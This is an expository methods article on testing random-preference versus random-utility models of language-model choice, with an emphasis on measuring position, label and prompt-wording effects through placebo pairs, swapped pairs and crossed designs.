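# Position and Label Effects in Tests of Random-Preference and Random-Utility Models of Language-Model Choice

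## Two models of random choice, and what both leave out

Stochastic choice theory studies choosers who give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Economists and psychologists developed it for people, who often change their answers even minutes later. Researchers now apply it to large language models, which generate text by sampling and so can also answer the same question in different ways. The theory explains this variation in two main ways. In a random-preference model, the chooser's preferences change from one occasion to the next. In a random-utility model, the preferences stay fixed and noise disturbs each choice. The two are hard to tell apart in a language model, partly because its answers also shift with the order of the options, their letter labels and the prompt format, which neither account includes.

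Suppose an experimenter asks a language model 100 times whether it would rather write a poem or fix a software bug, and it picks the poem 70 times. One explanation, the persona-mixture hypothesis, is that the model learned many characters from its training text and answers as one of them on each run. Each character has stable tastes, and 70% of the characters prefer poems. The other explanation needs only one character, who mildly prefers poems but sometimes picks the bug because sampling is random.

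Both explanations have counterparts in published work. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured preferences over a common set of tasks for six prompted personas and for the unprompted Assistant, and fitted a separate set of utilities to each. The tasks each persona liked most and least were the ones its prompt would suggest. Since the personas came from prompts, the result shows that a language model can produce several preference profiles, but leaves open whether it switches among them unprompted. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) instead estimated one set of utility parameters from 240 dilemmas and treated the variability of the answers as sampling noise, arguing that a single language model in a single setting is not a population of different decision-makers. That assumption would fail if the model's answers came from a mixture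 of personas.

### The two models defined

Write P(x, A) for the probability that a chooser picks option x from the menu A.

A random-preference model is a probability distribution over complete orderings of the options, from best to worst without ties. For each choice, the chooser draws one ordering and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. P(x, A), the probability of choosing x from menu A, is therefore the total probability of the orderings that place x above everything else in A.

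From here on, a random-utility model is one that gives every option x a fixed utility u(x). At each choice, the model adds new, independent noise ε(x) to each utility, and the chooser takes the option with the largest u(x) + ε(x). If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, then P(x, A) equals exp(u(x)) divided by the sum of exp(u(y)) over every option y in A. The log-odds of x against y, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their choice probabilities, is then u(x) − u(y).

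Adding a third task, summarising a report, shows the difference. Suppose that in the random-preference model, 40% of draws give the ordering poem, summary, bug; 30% give poem, bug, summary; and 30% give bug, summary, poem. Suppose also that the random-utility model has Gumbel noise and utilities of 0.85 for the poem, 0 for the bug and −0.41 for the summary. These numbers are invented for illustration.

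| Menu | Random-preference example | Random-utility example |
|---|---|---|
| Poem or bug | poem 70% | poem 70% |
| Bug or summary | bug 60% | bug 60% |
| Poem or summary | poem 70% | poem 78% |
| All three | poem 70%, bug 30%, summary 0% | poem 58%, bug 25%, summary 17% |

The two examples give the same results on the first two menus and different results on the others. In the left column, no ranking puts the summary first, so it is never chosen from the three-way menu, even though it is chosen 40% of the time when paired with the bug. In the right column, noise gives every option some chance of being chosen from any menu that includes it.

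Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call the two kinds of variation preference noise and response noise, and stress that one chooser can have both. Their evidence comes from people choosing between gambles. A model with only response noise predicts that people will pick a plainly inferior gamble much more often than they do, while a model with only preference noise predicts that they never will, though they sometimes do. Fitting only one kind of noise can also lead to wrong conclusions about people's preferences. In one of their calculations, a chooser who is risk-averse on average but has both kinds of noise picks an even chance of $10 or nothing over a sure $5 in 53% of choices. A persona mixture in which each persona also answers noisily would have both kinds of noise too. The persona study above in effect assumes such a mixture, because the utility model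 it fits to each persona includes noise.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

The term "random utility" varies in meaning across the literatures on this subject. Economists often use it for every set of choice probabilities that some distribution over orderings can produce, a family more clearly called the random-ordering family. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) uses "random utility" this way, as do Im's (2024) lecture slides on Tomasz Strzalecki's book *Stochastic Choice Theory*, which list a distribution over preferences, a distribution over utility functions and a randomly varying utility function as three equivalent formulations.

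The broad family contains both models defined above. A random-preference model belongs to it by definition. A random-utility model belongs because each draw of the noise puts the totals u(x) + ε(x) in some order, and a distribution over noise is therefore also a distribution over orderings. The right-hand column of the table illustrates this. A random-preference model reproduces it exactly with these weights, rounded to whole percentages:

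- poem, bug, summary: 35%
- poem, summary, bug: 23%
- bug, poem, summary: 19%
- summary, poem, bug: 12%
- bug, summary, poem: 6%
- summary, bug, poem: 5%

If an experimenter sees only how often each option is chosen from each menu, a good random-utility fit cannot rule out a random-preference model. Ruling it out requires some further restriction.

One way to make random utility testable is to restrict the noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, define random utility as a fixed utility plus any random term, and note that with finitely many options this additive form rules nothing out. The model becomes restrictive when the random terms must be independent and identically distributed across options, because the chance of choosing one option over another then depends only on the difference between their utilities.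 Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, calls these models strong utility and identifies strong stochastic transitivity as their defining property: if a is chosen over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then a is chosen over c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This property can fail if the size of the noise varies from pair to pair, so a test that relies on it also tests whether the noise is constant.

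An experimenter can instead limit which preferences the chooser may draw. A persona hypothesis with three personas is far easier to refute than one with a persona for every possible ordering. The limit can also come from theory. When the options are lotteries, the experimenter can require every drawn preference to obey expected utility theory, which values a lottery by the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that a chooser limited to these preferences never takes a lottery that another one dominates, whereas a chooser with one fixed expected utility and independent noise on each lottery sometimes does.

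Observing several choices by each chooser can identify the distribution of preferences without either limit. Im's slides give an example with four options. In the first population, half the choosers rank them y, x, w, z and half rank them x, y, z, w. In the second, half rank them y, x, z, w and half x, y, w, z. The choice rates from every menu are the same in both populations. But if each chooser chooses between x and y and then between z and w, those who pick y also pick w in the first population and z in the second. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) gives the general result that the distribution of preferences can be uniquely recovered if one can observe the joint distribution of choices across any number of menus.

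The same device separates the two columns of the table. Suppose the experimenter asks about poem or bug, then about poem or summary, in one conversation. If a persona drawn at the start keeps its ordering throughout, the poem wins both questions in 70% of conversations and neither in 30%, and never wins exactly one. With fixed utilities and fresh noise for each question, the poem wins both in 54%, neither in 7% and exactly one in 39%. Asking the questions in separate conversations loses this information, because each conversation may start with a new persona. But when both questions are in one conversation, the language model produces its second answer from text that includes the first, so the two answers may agree for reasons unrelated to a persona.

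Rates from single answers also cannot confirm that each persona has a stable preference. In Caliari and Petri's example, half a population ranks chicken over steak over frogs' legs, and the other half ranks steak over chicken over frogs' legs. A second population could produce the same rates on every menu even though none of its members maximises any preference. Half of its members pick chicken when the menu holds only chicken and steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are also on offer, and the rest do the reverse. This works for the whole population only because the original split is even. At 51 to 49, at least 2% of the choosers must have a real ordering. Caliari and Petri show, however, that almost all members of the random-ordering family allow for some share of choosers without one.

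### The missing presentation

In both models, the probability P(x, A) depends only on the option x and the menu A. A prompt also lists the options in some order, puts a letter or number beside each, and uses a particular wording and layout. A presentation effect is any change in choice that these features cause while the options stay the same. The position effect is the part due to an option's place in the list, and the label effect is the part due to its letter or other identifier.

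When position or label effects exist, the probability of choosing the poem over the bug depends on how the options are presented. The 70% in the opening example might be an average of 80% with the poem first and 60% with the poem second. It might also come from a language model that has no preference between the tasks and always picks the first option, if the experimenter's script listed the poem first in 70 of the 100 prompts. Either choice model will fit the 70%, but the fit will carry over to the next experiment only if the mix of presentations stays the same.

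### Utility over letters

The way language models sample tokens seems to settle the contest in favour of random utility without any experiment. At each step, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far sampling spreads beyond the highest-scoring token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) states that drawing from the softmax gives exactly the same probabilities as adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every logit and choosing the token with the largest total. At temperature 1, a 70/30 split between two answer tokens means their logits differ by 0.85. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and changes the split to 84/16.

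The mathematics is correct, but the options in it are tokens. In Buchanan and Foster's example prompt, option A is a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B is one with 12% and 20%. The reply must be "A" or "B", so the logits belong to those letters. If the experimenter swaps the portfolios, the letter A stands for the riskier one, and the language model computes new logits from the changed text. The architecture does not force the new logit of B to equal the old logit of A. Fixed scores plus noise describe each prompt separately and do not constrain how choices relate across prompts, which is where a stable preference between portfolios would have to appear.

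Buchanan and Foster therefore test stability. Their reflexivity axiom requires labels for the same alternative to receive the same utility and therefore the same probability. Reflexivity was one of the two weakest of their six diagnostics, because moving an option within the menu could change the value a language model assigned to it. The ranking of the assets was more stable than the strength of preference, and they report that the instability is observable in choices only near indifference.

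The softmax result also doesn't explain where the 70/30 split comes from. A language model could set its logits 0.85 apart because 70% of the characters in its training text prefer poems, or because it has one mild preference of its own, and the final-token probabilities would be the same. If the model writes out reasoning before it answers, its overall answer rate is an average over many softmaxes, one for each piece of reasoning it might have sampled. That average resembles what economists call a mixed logit, in which the utilities vary. *MixDPO* (2026) cites a theorem of Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that, under mild conditions, mixed logits can approximate arbitrarily closely any random-utility model in the broad sense. Softmax sampling is therefore compatible with more or less the whole random-ordering family.

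### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, model presentation effects by replacing the menu A with a pair (A, f). The frame f is observable information, such as the order of candidates on a ballot, that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. For stochastic choice, this gives P(x, A, f), the probability of choosing x from A under presentation f. Because f excludes information that rationally matters, a change of prompt format that also alters what an option offers counts as a change of menu.

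One of Salant and Rubinstein's examples is a chooser who goes down a list and takes the first option above some threshold of quality, or the last option if none qualifies. In this example and several others, the frame selects an ordering and the chooser maximises it. An observer who knows that frames matter but does not record them sees only which options the chooser sometimes picks. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, without further structure, for every pattern of sometimes-chosen options there is a frame-dependent chooser who generates it. If a script shuffles the options shown to a language model and does not record the order, and each order triggers its own ranking, the pooled answers are those of a random-preference model whose "personas" are the orders of the list.

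Recording the frame solves that problem, but the theory still has to link one frame to another. One natural way is to treat "poem, listed first" and "poem, listed second" as separate options, each with its own place in every ordering. Both choice models then apply to the enlarged set of options with their mathematics unchanged, but fewer possible observations could refute them.

Take three items a, b and c, and ignore presentation for a moment. Any single ordering can agree with at most two of the three statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", because all three together form a cycle. The random-ordering family consists of averages of such deterministic choosers, or in the language of *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018), it is their convex hull. An average of numbers that never exceed 2 does not exceed 2 either, which gives the triangle condition:

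P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

Now write a1 for "a, listed first" and a2 for "a, listed second", and likewise for b and c. A question about two items always sets a first-listed version of one against a second-listed version of the other. There are six such questions, and they link the six versions in a single loop:

a1 over b2, b2 over c1, c1 over a2, a2 over b1, b1 over c2, c2 over a1

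No question compares a1 with b1, so no triangle remains. An ordering can agree with any five of the six statements but not all six, because together they form a cycle. By the same averaging argument, the six rates sum to at most 5.

This is a far weaker constraint. The six rates include each leg of the old triangle twice, once in each listing order, so averaging over the two orders gives three rates that may sum to as much as 2.5, where the limit used to be 2. If a chooser prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each 80% of the time, with no presentation effect, the three rates sum to 2.4 and violate the triangle condition. The loop condition fails to detect this strong circularity, because the six rates sum to only 4.8. The loss can be roughly measured by drawing each rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Counting cycles in both directions, these random rates violate the triangle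 condition one time in three and the loop condition one time in 360.

The problem gets worse if the experimenter also varies whether the first option is labeled A or B. Each item then has four versions, and the twelve questions form two separate loops of six. Data from one loop don't constrain the other, and every new prompt format adds more loops.

The model rules out more choice patterns if it restricts what a frame can do. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) studies options that a seller may highlight, with highlighting as the frame. Each option has one utility when plain and another, never lower, when highlighted. That assumption is enough to make the model refutable. In the paper's example, buyers choose product a 70% of the time when the seller highlights nothing, 45% when the seller highlights only b or only c, and 10% when the seller highlights both. No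 population of such utility maximisers produces these shares, even though highlighting a's rivals should reduce a's share. Highlighting b alone takes 25 points from a, as does highlighting c alone, so highlighting both can take at most 50 points and should leave a with at least 20%.

The same assumption restores the test on the loop. Suppose that every ordering ranks the first-listed version of an item above its second-listed version. An ordering that puts b2 over c1 and a2 over b1 then contains the chain a2, b1, b2, c1, c2, which rules out both c1 over a2 and c2 over a1. Checking the other cases in the same way shows that an ordering can agree with at most four of the six statements. The six rates therefore sum to at most 4 and the order-averaged rates to at most 2, so the circular chooser, with its total of 4.8, fails the test again. The argument also holds if the second position is the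 favoured one, or if different personas favour different positions. It fails if, for a single persona, coming first helps some items and hurts others.

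## Measuring position, label and format effects first

Before fitting either choice model, an experimenter needs to know how much presentation alone changes the answers. Placebo pairs show whether a language model favours a position or letter. Swapped pairs measure the combined effect of position and letter on real choices, a crossed design separates the two, and varied wordings show how much the results depend on one prompt. Log-odds are the most useful scale for these measurements, because the same presentation effect can be large or small in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a choice rate of 50% to 62%, but a rate of 98% only to 98.8%.

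### Placebo pairs

A placebo pair offers the same option twice, for example "A: write a poem" and "B: write a poem". Since the contents are identical, any lean towards one answer has to come from presentation.

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment included placebo menus, which paired a portfolio with itself. They combined 17 expected returns with 10 standard deviations to make 170 portfolios, with one placebo menu for each. In June 2026 they tested twelve models, all without a reasoning stage. Seven were open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each prompt ended with "I choose Option", and they took the next token as the choice. For the open-weight models, they read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they drew 20 answers per placebo menu.

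Their reflexivity index summarises the result for a menu:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The index is twice the share of the letter chosen less often, so it is 1 when the two letters split evenly and 0 when the model always chooses the same one. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average score, 0.836, which means an average split of 58 to 42. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.797 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.269. The other nine models all scored below 0.09. Among them, GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000, so on a typical placebo menu these two gave the same letter almost every time.

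The index ignores direction, so a language model that always picks A gets the same score as one that picks A on half the menus and B on the other half. Lowering the sampling temperature also pushes the index towards 0 for any model that favours one option. Small samples lower it too. With 20 answers per menu, a model equally likely to pick either option would score about 0.82 on average, because 20 answers rarely split exactly ten and ten. An experimenter should therefore report the signed log-odds of A over B next to the index, with the temperature and the number of answers.

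A more serious limit is that a lean on identical options may not carry over to different ones. Gemma 4 31B's average index rounds to 0.0000, which requires log-odds beyond 7 on nearly all of its placebo menus. On real pairs of portfolios, its average lean was only 0.57. One possible reason is that the model falls back on a default letter when neither answer is better. The placebo result establishes that a lean exists, but not how much it affects choices between different options.

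The placebo score also doesn't predict how a model reacts to a larger menu. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk, and checked whether the odds between the original two stayed the same. On an index where 1 means no change, the models ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. They write that these scores covary strongly with reflexivity, but the correlation across their twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on the menu test, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327.

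### Swapped pairs

A swapped pair presents two different options in both orders. In the opening example, a language model chose the poem 80% of the time when it came first and 60% when it came second. The log-odds of choosing the first-listed option are therefore 1.39 when the poem is first and −0.41 when it is second. Their average, 0.49, is the model's bias towards the first position. Half their difference, 0.90, is its preference for the poem with that bias removed.

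Showing each pair in only one order cannot give this information, even with a very large sample. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated a study in which a model decides which of two European parties is more right-wing, and kept the original order of each pair. The model chose the first-listed party in 46.6% of 347,801 pairs. Because the original files list the parties by country and then by name, that figure could reflect a bias towards the second position or a real difference between the parties listed first and second.

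Buchanan and Foster presented every real pair in both orders. In their main sample, the average lean towards the first option ran from −0.57 in Gemma 4, the only model that favoured the second option, to 1.38 in Qwen 3 14B. These leans can be compared with the effect of expected return. With the risk term held fixed, one extra percentage point of return added 0.039 to the log-odds in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.482 in Gemma 4. Dividing each lean by these figures shows that coming first had the same effect as about 4.5 extra percentage points of return in Llama 3.1 8B, while coming second had the same effect as about 0.4 points in Gemma 4. Position therefore mattered more relative to return in Llama, although Llama had the best placebo score and Gemma 4 one of the worst.

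#### Close options

Position bias changes the chosen option most often when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster counted how often each open-weight model favoured the same slot in both orders, meaning that position rather than content determined the choice. They tested each model on three kinds of pairs, with 180 pairs of each kind.

| Kind of pair | Pairs decided by position | Average strength of preference (log-odds) |
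|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better in both return and risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Different portfolios of equal estimated utility | 42% | 1.8 |

These results conflict with Buchanan and Foster's claim, in the main text of the same paper, that the bias appears only when the two portfolios are identical and therefore has no economic consequence. The pairs in the second and third rows contain different portfolios, so a model that picks by slot gives its user a different investment depending on the order. In the second row, the share of pairs decided by slot ranged from 4% for Gemma 4 to 20% for Qwen 3 8B. Only the 0% for clearly unequal portfolios supports the claim that position does no harm.

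A constant lean would produce a similar pattern, because a lean of 1 reverses a preference of 0.5 but not one of 6. So the rise from 0% to 42% doesn't show that the lean itself grows as the options get closer. To check this separately, Buchanan and Foster sorted pairs into three groups by predicted difficulty. The largest difference in average lean between groups was 0.90 in Gemma 2 and 0.85 in Gemma 4, but only 0.07 in Llama 3.1 70B. A single number therefore describes the lean across these groups fairly well for Llama 3.1 70B but badly for the two Gemma models.

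The estimate also depends on which pairs the experimenter samples. In Buchanan and Foster's main sample, which an algorithm had selected to reveal risk attitudes efficiently, Qwen 3 8B leaned towards the first option by 0.30. When they drew pairs at random from the same grid, it leaned towards the second by 0.99 on average, with values between −1.06 and −0.92 across ten draws. Because the draws agreed so closely, sampling error is unlikely to explain the change of sign. Most of the other models changed much less. It is safest to measure the lean on the same pairs that will later be used to distinguish the two choice models.

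#### Lean or noise

Many experiments present two options in both orders, collect one answer for each order, and count how often the model picks the same slot both times. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this count to data on "AI-AI bias", the tendency of language models to prefer text written by language models over text written by people. In experiments by Laurito and colleagues (2025), models chose between a human and a machine description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Żatuchin examined 27 runs from January 2025 that recorded how often the model picked the first-listed text, and found that the share of items where the model picked the same slot both times ranged from 0.08 to 0.84, with a median of 0.40.

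Random choice could produce this median without any position effect. A chooser that picks the poem 70% of the time regardless of order will pick the same slot in both orders 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). But random choice alone would make "first both times" and "second both times" equally common. The overall rate of choosing the first option shows any imbalance between the two. In these runs it ranged from 11% to 92%, which random choice cannot explain. Buchanan and Foster's shares don't have this problem because they come from the models' probabilities, not from single sampled answers. An experimenter without access to probabilities should ask the question several times in each order.

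Żatuchin's reanalysis also shows that position bias can vary widely with the material. Llama 3.1 70B chose by slot for 72% of the product descriptions it had written itself, against 26% of those from other models. With the slot-driven items left out, it chose its own descriptions over the human ones 83% of the time, up from 63%. Position bias can also change between runs. In two runs on the same film summaries on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other. These are old models, but the check that exposed the problem is easy to run. Researchers can repeat part of the measurement during the main experiment and compare the results.

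Position effects can also be small. Denney and DiGiuseppe tested JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. When JEV judged which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of interest rates, it favoured the second answer by 3.6 percentage points. When it judged which of two answers about the US debt ceiling showed more uncertainty, it favoured the first by 0.3 points.

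Yet reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first task and 8.5% in the second. Inconsistency between identical requests explains only part of this, since repeating 1,000 requests changed the choice in 2% of cases. The average lean can therefore be near zero even when order effects favour the first slot in some pairs and the second in others. In the interest-rate task, the winner changed mainly in close pairs. It changed in 37% of pairs where JEV gave its chosen answer a probability below 50% (which was possible because "equal" was a third option), and in none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability exceeded 95%.

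TypeSafe, which makes JEV, has not published JEV's architecture, so the result may not extend to chat models. TypeSafe also says that JEV leans towards the first option, the opposite of what Denney and DiGiuseppe found in the interest-rate task. For comparison, they ran GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI chat model. It chose the first-listed survey answer more often than human raters did, but the second-listed party more often than expert placements implied. The direction of the lean may therefore depend on the question as well as the model.

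### Moving letters independently of positions

If A always labels the first option and B the second, swapping the options changes each one's position and letter together. Buchanan and Foster's main prompts label options this way, so their measured lean combines a position effect and a label effect. A lean of 0.6 towards the first position and an equal lean towards the letter B would cancel, so a swapped pair would show neither, but replacing the letters with neutral symbols would reveal the position effect.

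A crossed design separates position effects from label effects by using all four combinations of order and lettering. In the table's invented example, the preference for the poem is 0.4. Coming first adds 0.2 and coming second subtracts 0.2, while the label A adds 0.6 and the label B subtracts 0.6.

| Prompt lists | Log-odds of the poem | Poem chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A: poem, then B: bug | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 77% |
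| B: poem, then A: bug | 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.0 | 50% |
| B: bug, then A: poem | 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 69% |
| A: bug, then B: poem | 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 40% |

An ordinary swapped pair uses only the top and bottom rows and gives a combined lean of 0.8. With all four rows, the position effect is half the difference between the poem-first and poem-second averages: (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The label effect is half the difference between the poem-as-A and poem-as-B averages: (1.0 − (−0.2))/2 = 0.6.

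The design can also be used to check the assumption that adding separate position and label effects describes the data. If it does, the two prompts that list A before B should give the same average preference for the poem as the two that list B before A. Here both averages are 0.4. A difference would mean that the unusual lettering had changed the apparent preference between the tasks.

With 100 answers per prompt and choice rates near 50%, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.10, so its 95% interval extends about 0.2 either side of the estimate. Halving that interval takes 400 answers per prompt. Placebo pairs give a quicker first check because they need only two prompts, one listing A first and one listing B first. A model that chooses by letter gives the same letter both times, while one that chooses by position switches letters. The results apply only to the labels tested,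 so numbers, symbols or unlabelled options need their own measurement.

#### The dispute over letter and position

Researchers disagree about whether position or label has the larger effect. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models. By their account, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that letters mattered more. Moving the letters to other positions barely changed the models' unevenness across options, but removing them reduced it sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, removing the letters cut GPT-3.5's unevenness score from 5.5 to 1.0. Falcon-7B-Instruct's score fell from 28.7 to 13.7, leaving almost half of the original unevenness to be explained by something other than letters.

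The letter chosen most often also varied between models. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers balanced across letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 chose C most often, at 32.3%. But removing the letters is an imperfect control. It lowered the models' accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CSQA, a test of common-sense knowledge, because the experimenters then had to score the likelihood of each answer's text.

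Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) reported that reordering the options lowered performance by 13% to 75%. This is strong evidence of a presentation effect, but if the letters stay in alphabetical order, reordering changes each option's letter and position together. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that 43 models favoured A even after they randomised the order of the options. If A always came first, either the letter or the position could explain that preference. Rupprecht and colleagues, by contrast, found a bias towards options late in the list.

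Brucks and Toubia varied five features of the prompt in a design with 32 combinations. GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 combinations removed the problem. Telling the model that the options were in random order did not help. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from tokens and differs from model to model. But Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference in their results when they replaced A and B with randomly selected tokens, which would suggest a position effect, though they give no figures.

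The evidence is too mixed to conclude that one effect can generally be ignored. The crossed design settles the question for a particular model and prompt, but it needs twice as many prompts as swapped pairs. Denney and DiGiuseppe used all four combinations of order and lettering in three additional text-comparison tasks, so the design is practical for thousands of pairs.

### Several wordings

Swapping and crossing leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, so neither can detect an effect of its wording or layout. The experimenter has to repeat the measurements with other prompts that describe the same options. Buchanan and Foster tried two alternatives to their original prompt on the seven open-weight models. One presented the portfolios as compact lines of figures. The other kept full sentences but used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". The reflexivity index moved a great deal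 in some models:

| Model | Original prompt | Compact lines | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.487 | 0.173 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.725 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.809 | 0.400 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No prompt produced the least bias in every model. The neutral synonyms made Gemma 2's choices between identical portfolios far more lopsided and Qwen 3 8B's slightly less lopsided. An experimenter who used only the original prompt would have concluded that Gemma 2 was fairly unbiased and Ministral heavily biased, but with the compact prompt, Gemma 2 was more biased than Ministral.

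Wording also changed the preferences that Buchanan and Foster estimated after correcting for position. Their risk-aversion estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with neutral synonyms and 0.0002 with compact lines, which is close to indifference to risk. Gemma 4's estimates stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Swapping the options cannot remove such a format effect, because the wording changes how the model trades return against risk in both orders. Experimenters can average over wordings, but the average depends on which wordings they include.

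Some findings about format sensitivity are more reassuring, but they concern how models rank against each other. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models questions about cultural values and varied the topic and the role the model played. For eleven of the models, they also varied the language and the sampling temperature. The models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but their rank order largely held. Didenko and colleagues also cite PromptEval, a method for estimating performance across many prompt templates. Across 100 templates for MMLU, the performance gap between the best and worst template for a given subject averaged about 10%, but the ranking of models by their average performance across subjects barely changed.

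A stable ranking is enough to tell which of two models is more secular or more accurate. But the comparison between random preference and random utility uses one model's choice probabilities, which shift with the wording even when the ranking is stable. A pattern that appears under one wording and disappears under another is weak evidence for either account, so the experimenter should check each wording separately before pooling the results.

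The measurements also need repeating after any change to the model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, with a penalty for treating identical portfolios unequally. The model's reflexivity index rose from 0.836 to 0.994 for one target and to 0.987 for the other. Training can therefore change position bias, and a result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

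### Models that reason before answering

Didenko and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not eliminate the bias in earlier work. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain before choosing, to test whether this would reduce the bias by making the models attend to the options. The average lean grew in size in all four. It still favoured the first option in three of them, but in Qwen 3 8B it switched to the second, which the table shows as a negative number.

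| Model | Lean without reasoning | Lean with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 |

Reasoning also made the models more sensitive to the portfolios, so part of the increase in the lean toward the first option could reflect less noisy choices in general. The lean still grows after dividing by the effect of one percentage point of return, which adjusts for this. The advantage of coming first rises from about 4.5 to about 14 percentage points of return in Llama 3.1 8B, and from about 3 to about 8 in Gemma 2.

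Another part of the increase could come from measuring the lean at the final token. Once a model has written that A is better, the probability of the token "A" is close to 1, however likely its reasoning was to favour A. Suppose 60% of a model's explanations favour A and 40% favour B, and each makes the matching letter 99% likely. The average log-odds at the final token is then 0.92, but the model answers A about 60% of the time overall, a log-odds of 0.40. To measure the lean in the model's choices, the experimenter has to generate many explanations for each presentation and count the answers.

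Counting is sometimes the only option. Denney and DiGiuseppe note that OpenAI returns no token probabilities for GPT-6 Luna when it reasons, and they ran it with reasoning switched off. Buchanan and Foster's four models are much smaller than current frontier systems, and they reasoned because the prompt asked them to. The results from these four models are a reason to measure position effects again with reasoning switched on, but a poor guide to how large those effects will be in a model trained to reason at length.

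## How presentation effects forge or hide the signatures in single answers

Researchers compare the two choice models by looking for signatures, patterns in the choice rates that one model permits and the other forbids. Position and label effects can create a signature in a chooser that otherwise lacks it, or remove it from one that has it. Three signatures separate random preference from random utility: choices of dominated options, failures of strong stochastic transitivity, and changes in choice when both lotteries become less likely to pay. A fourth pattern, the failure of regularity, counts against both models. Researchers test for all four using only the rates of single answers, not whether answers within one conversation agree.

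| Pattern | Random preference | Random utility |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a dominated option | Never, if every ordering respects dominance | Sometimes |
| Failing strong stochastic transitivity | Allowed, within the triangle condition | Never |
| Scaling down both lotteries' winning chances | Same choice rates, if every preference obeys expected utility | Rates move towards one half |
| A new option raising the share of an old one | Never | Never |

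A presentation effect can be modelled as a lean or a tremble. A lean, used in the measurements above, adds a constant to the log-odds of the option in the favoured position. A tremble is a fixed probability that an answer ignores the preference altogether. In a position-driven tremble, those answers go to a particular slot or letter. The two differ most when one option is much better. If an option has log-odds of 6, a lean of 2 against it lowers its choice rate only from 99.8% to 98.2%, while a tremble that sends 10% of answers to the other slot lowers it to about 90%. Numbers below without a named source are invented for illustration.

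### Dominated options

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A sure $5 dominates a sure $4. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for at least one amount.

A random-preference chooser whose orderings all respect dominance never picks a dominated option, but a random-utility chooser can pick one because of noise. With Gumbel noise, it picks the dominated option in 27% of choices when the utilities differ by 1, in 5% when they differ by 3 and in 0.2% when they differ by 6.

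Bhatia and Loomes showed that human choices fit neither model exactly. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (1998), Loomes and Sugden gave participants each decision problem twice. Participants chose dominated options less often than a fixed utility with added noise predicted, but they did sometimes choose them, which random preference rules out. Loomes and Sugden also tested a third explanation, a constant error rate on every problem, which generally performed poorly.

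A natural repair is to combine random preference with an occasional error, or tremble, which lets the model produce a dominated choice now and then. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted various combinations to two samples of 46 people, each of whom faced 90 pairwise choices. The best-fitting model combined random preferences with a tremble and used a theory of risk in which people may give some probabilities too much weight. In a language model, however, the errors may depend on an option's position, in which case the rate of dominated choices changes with the order of the list.

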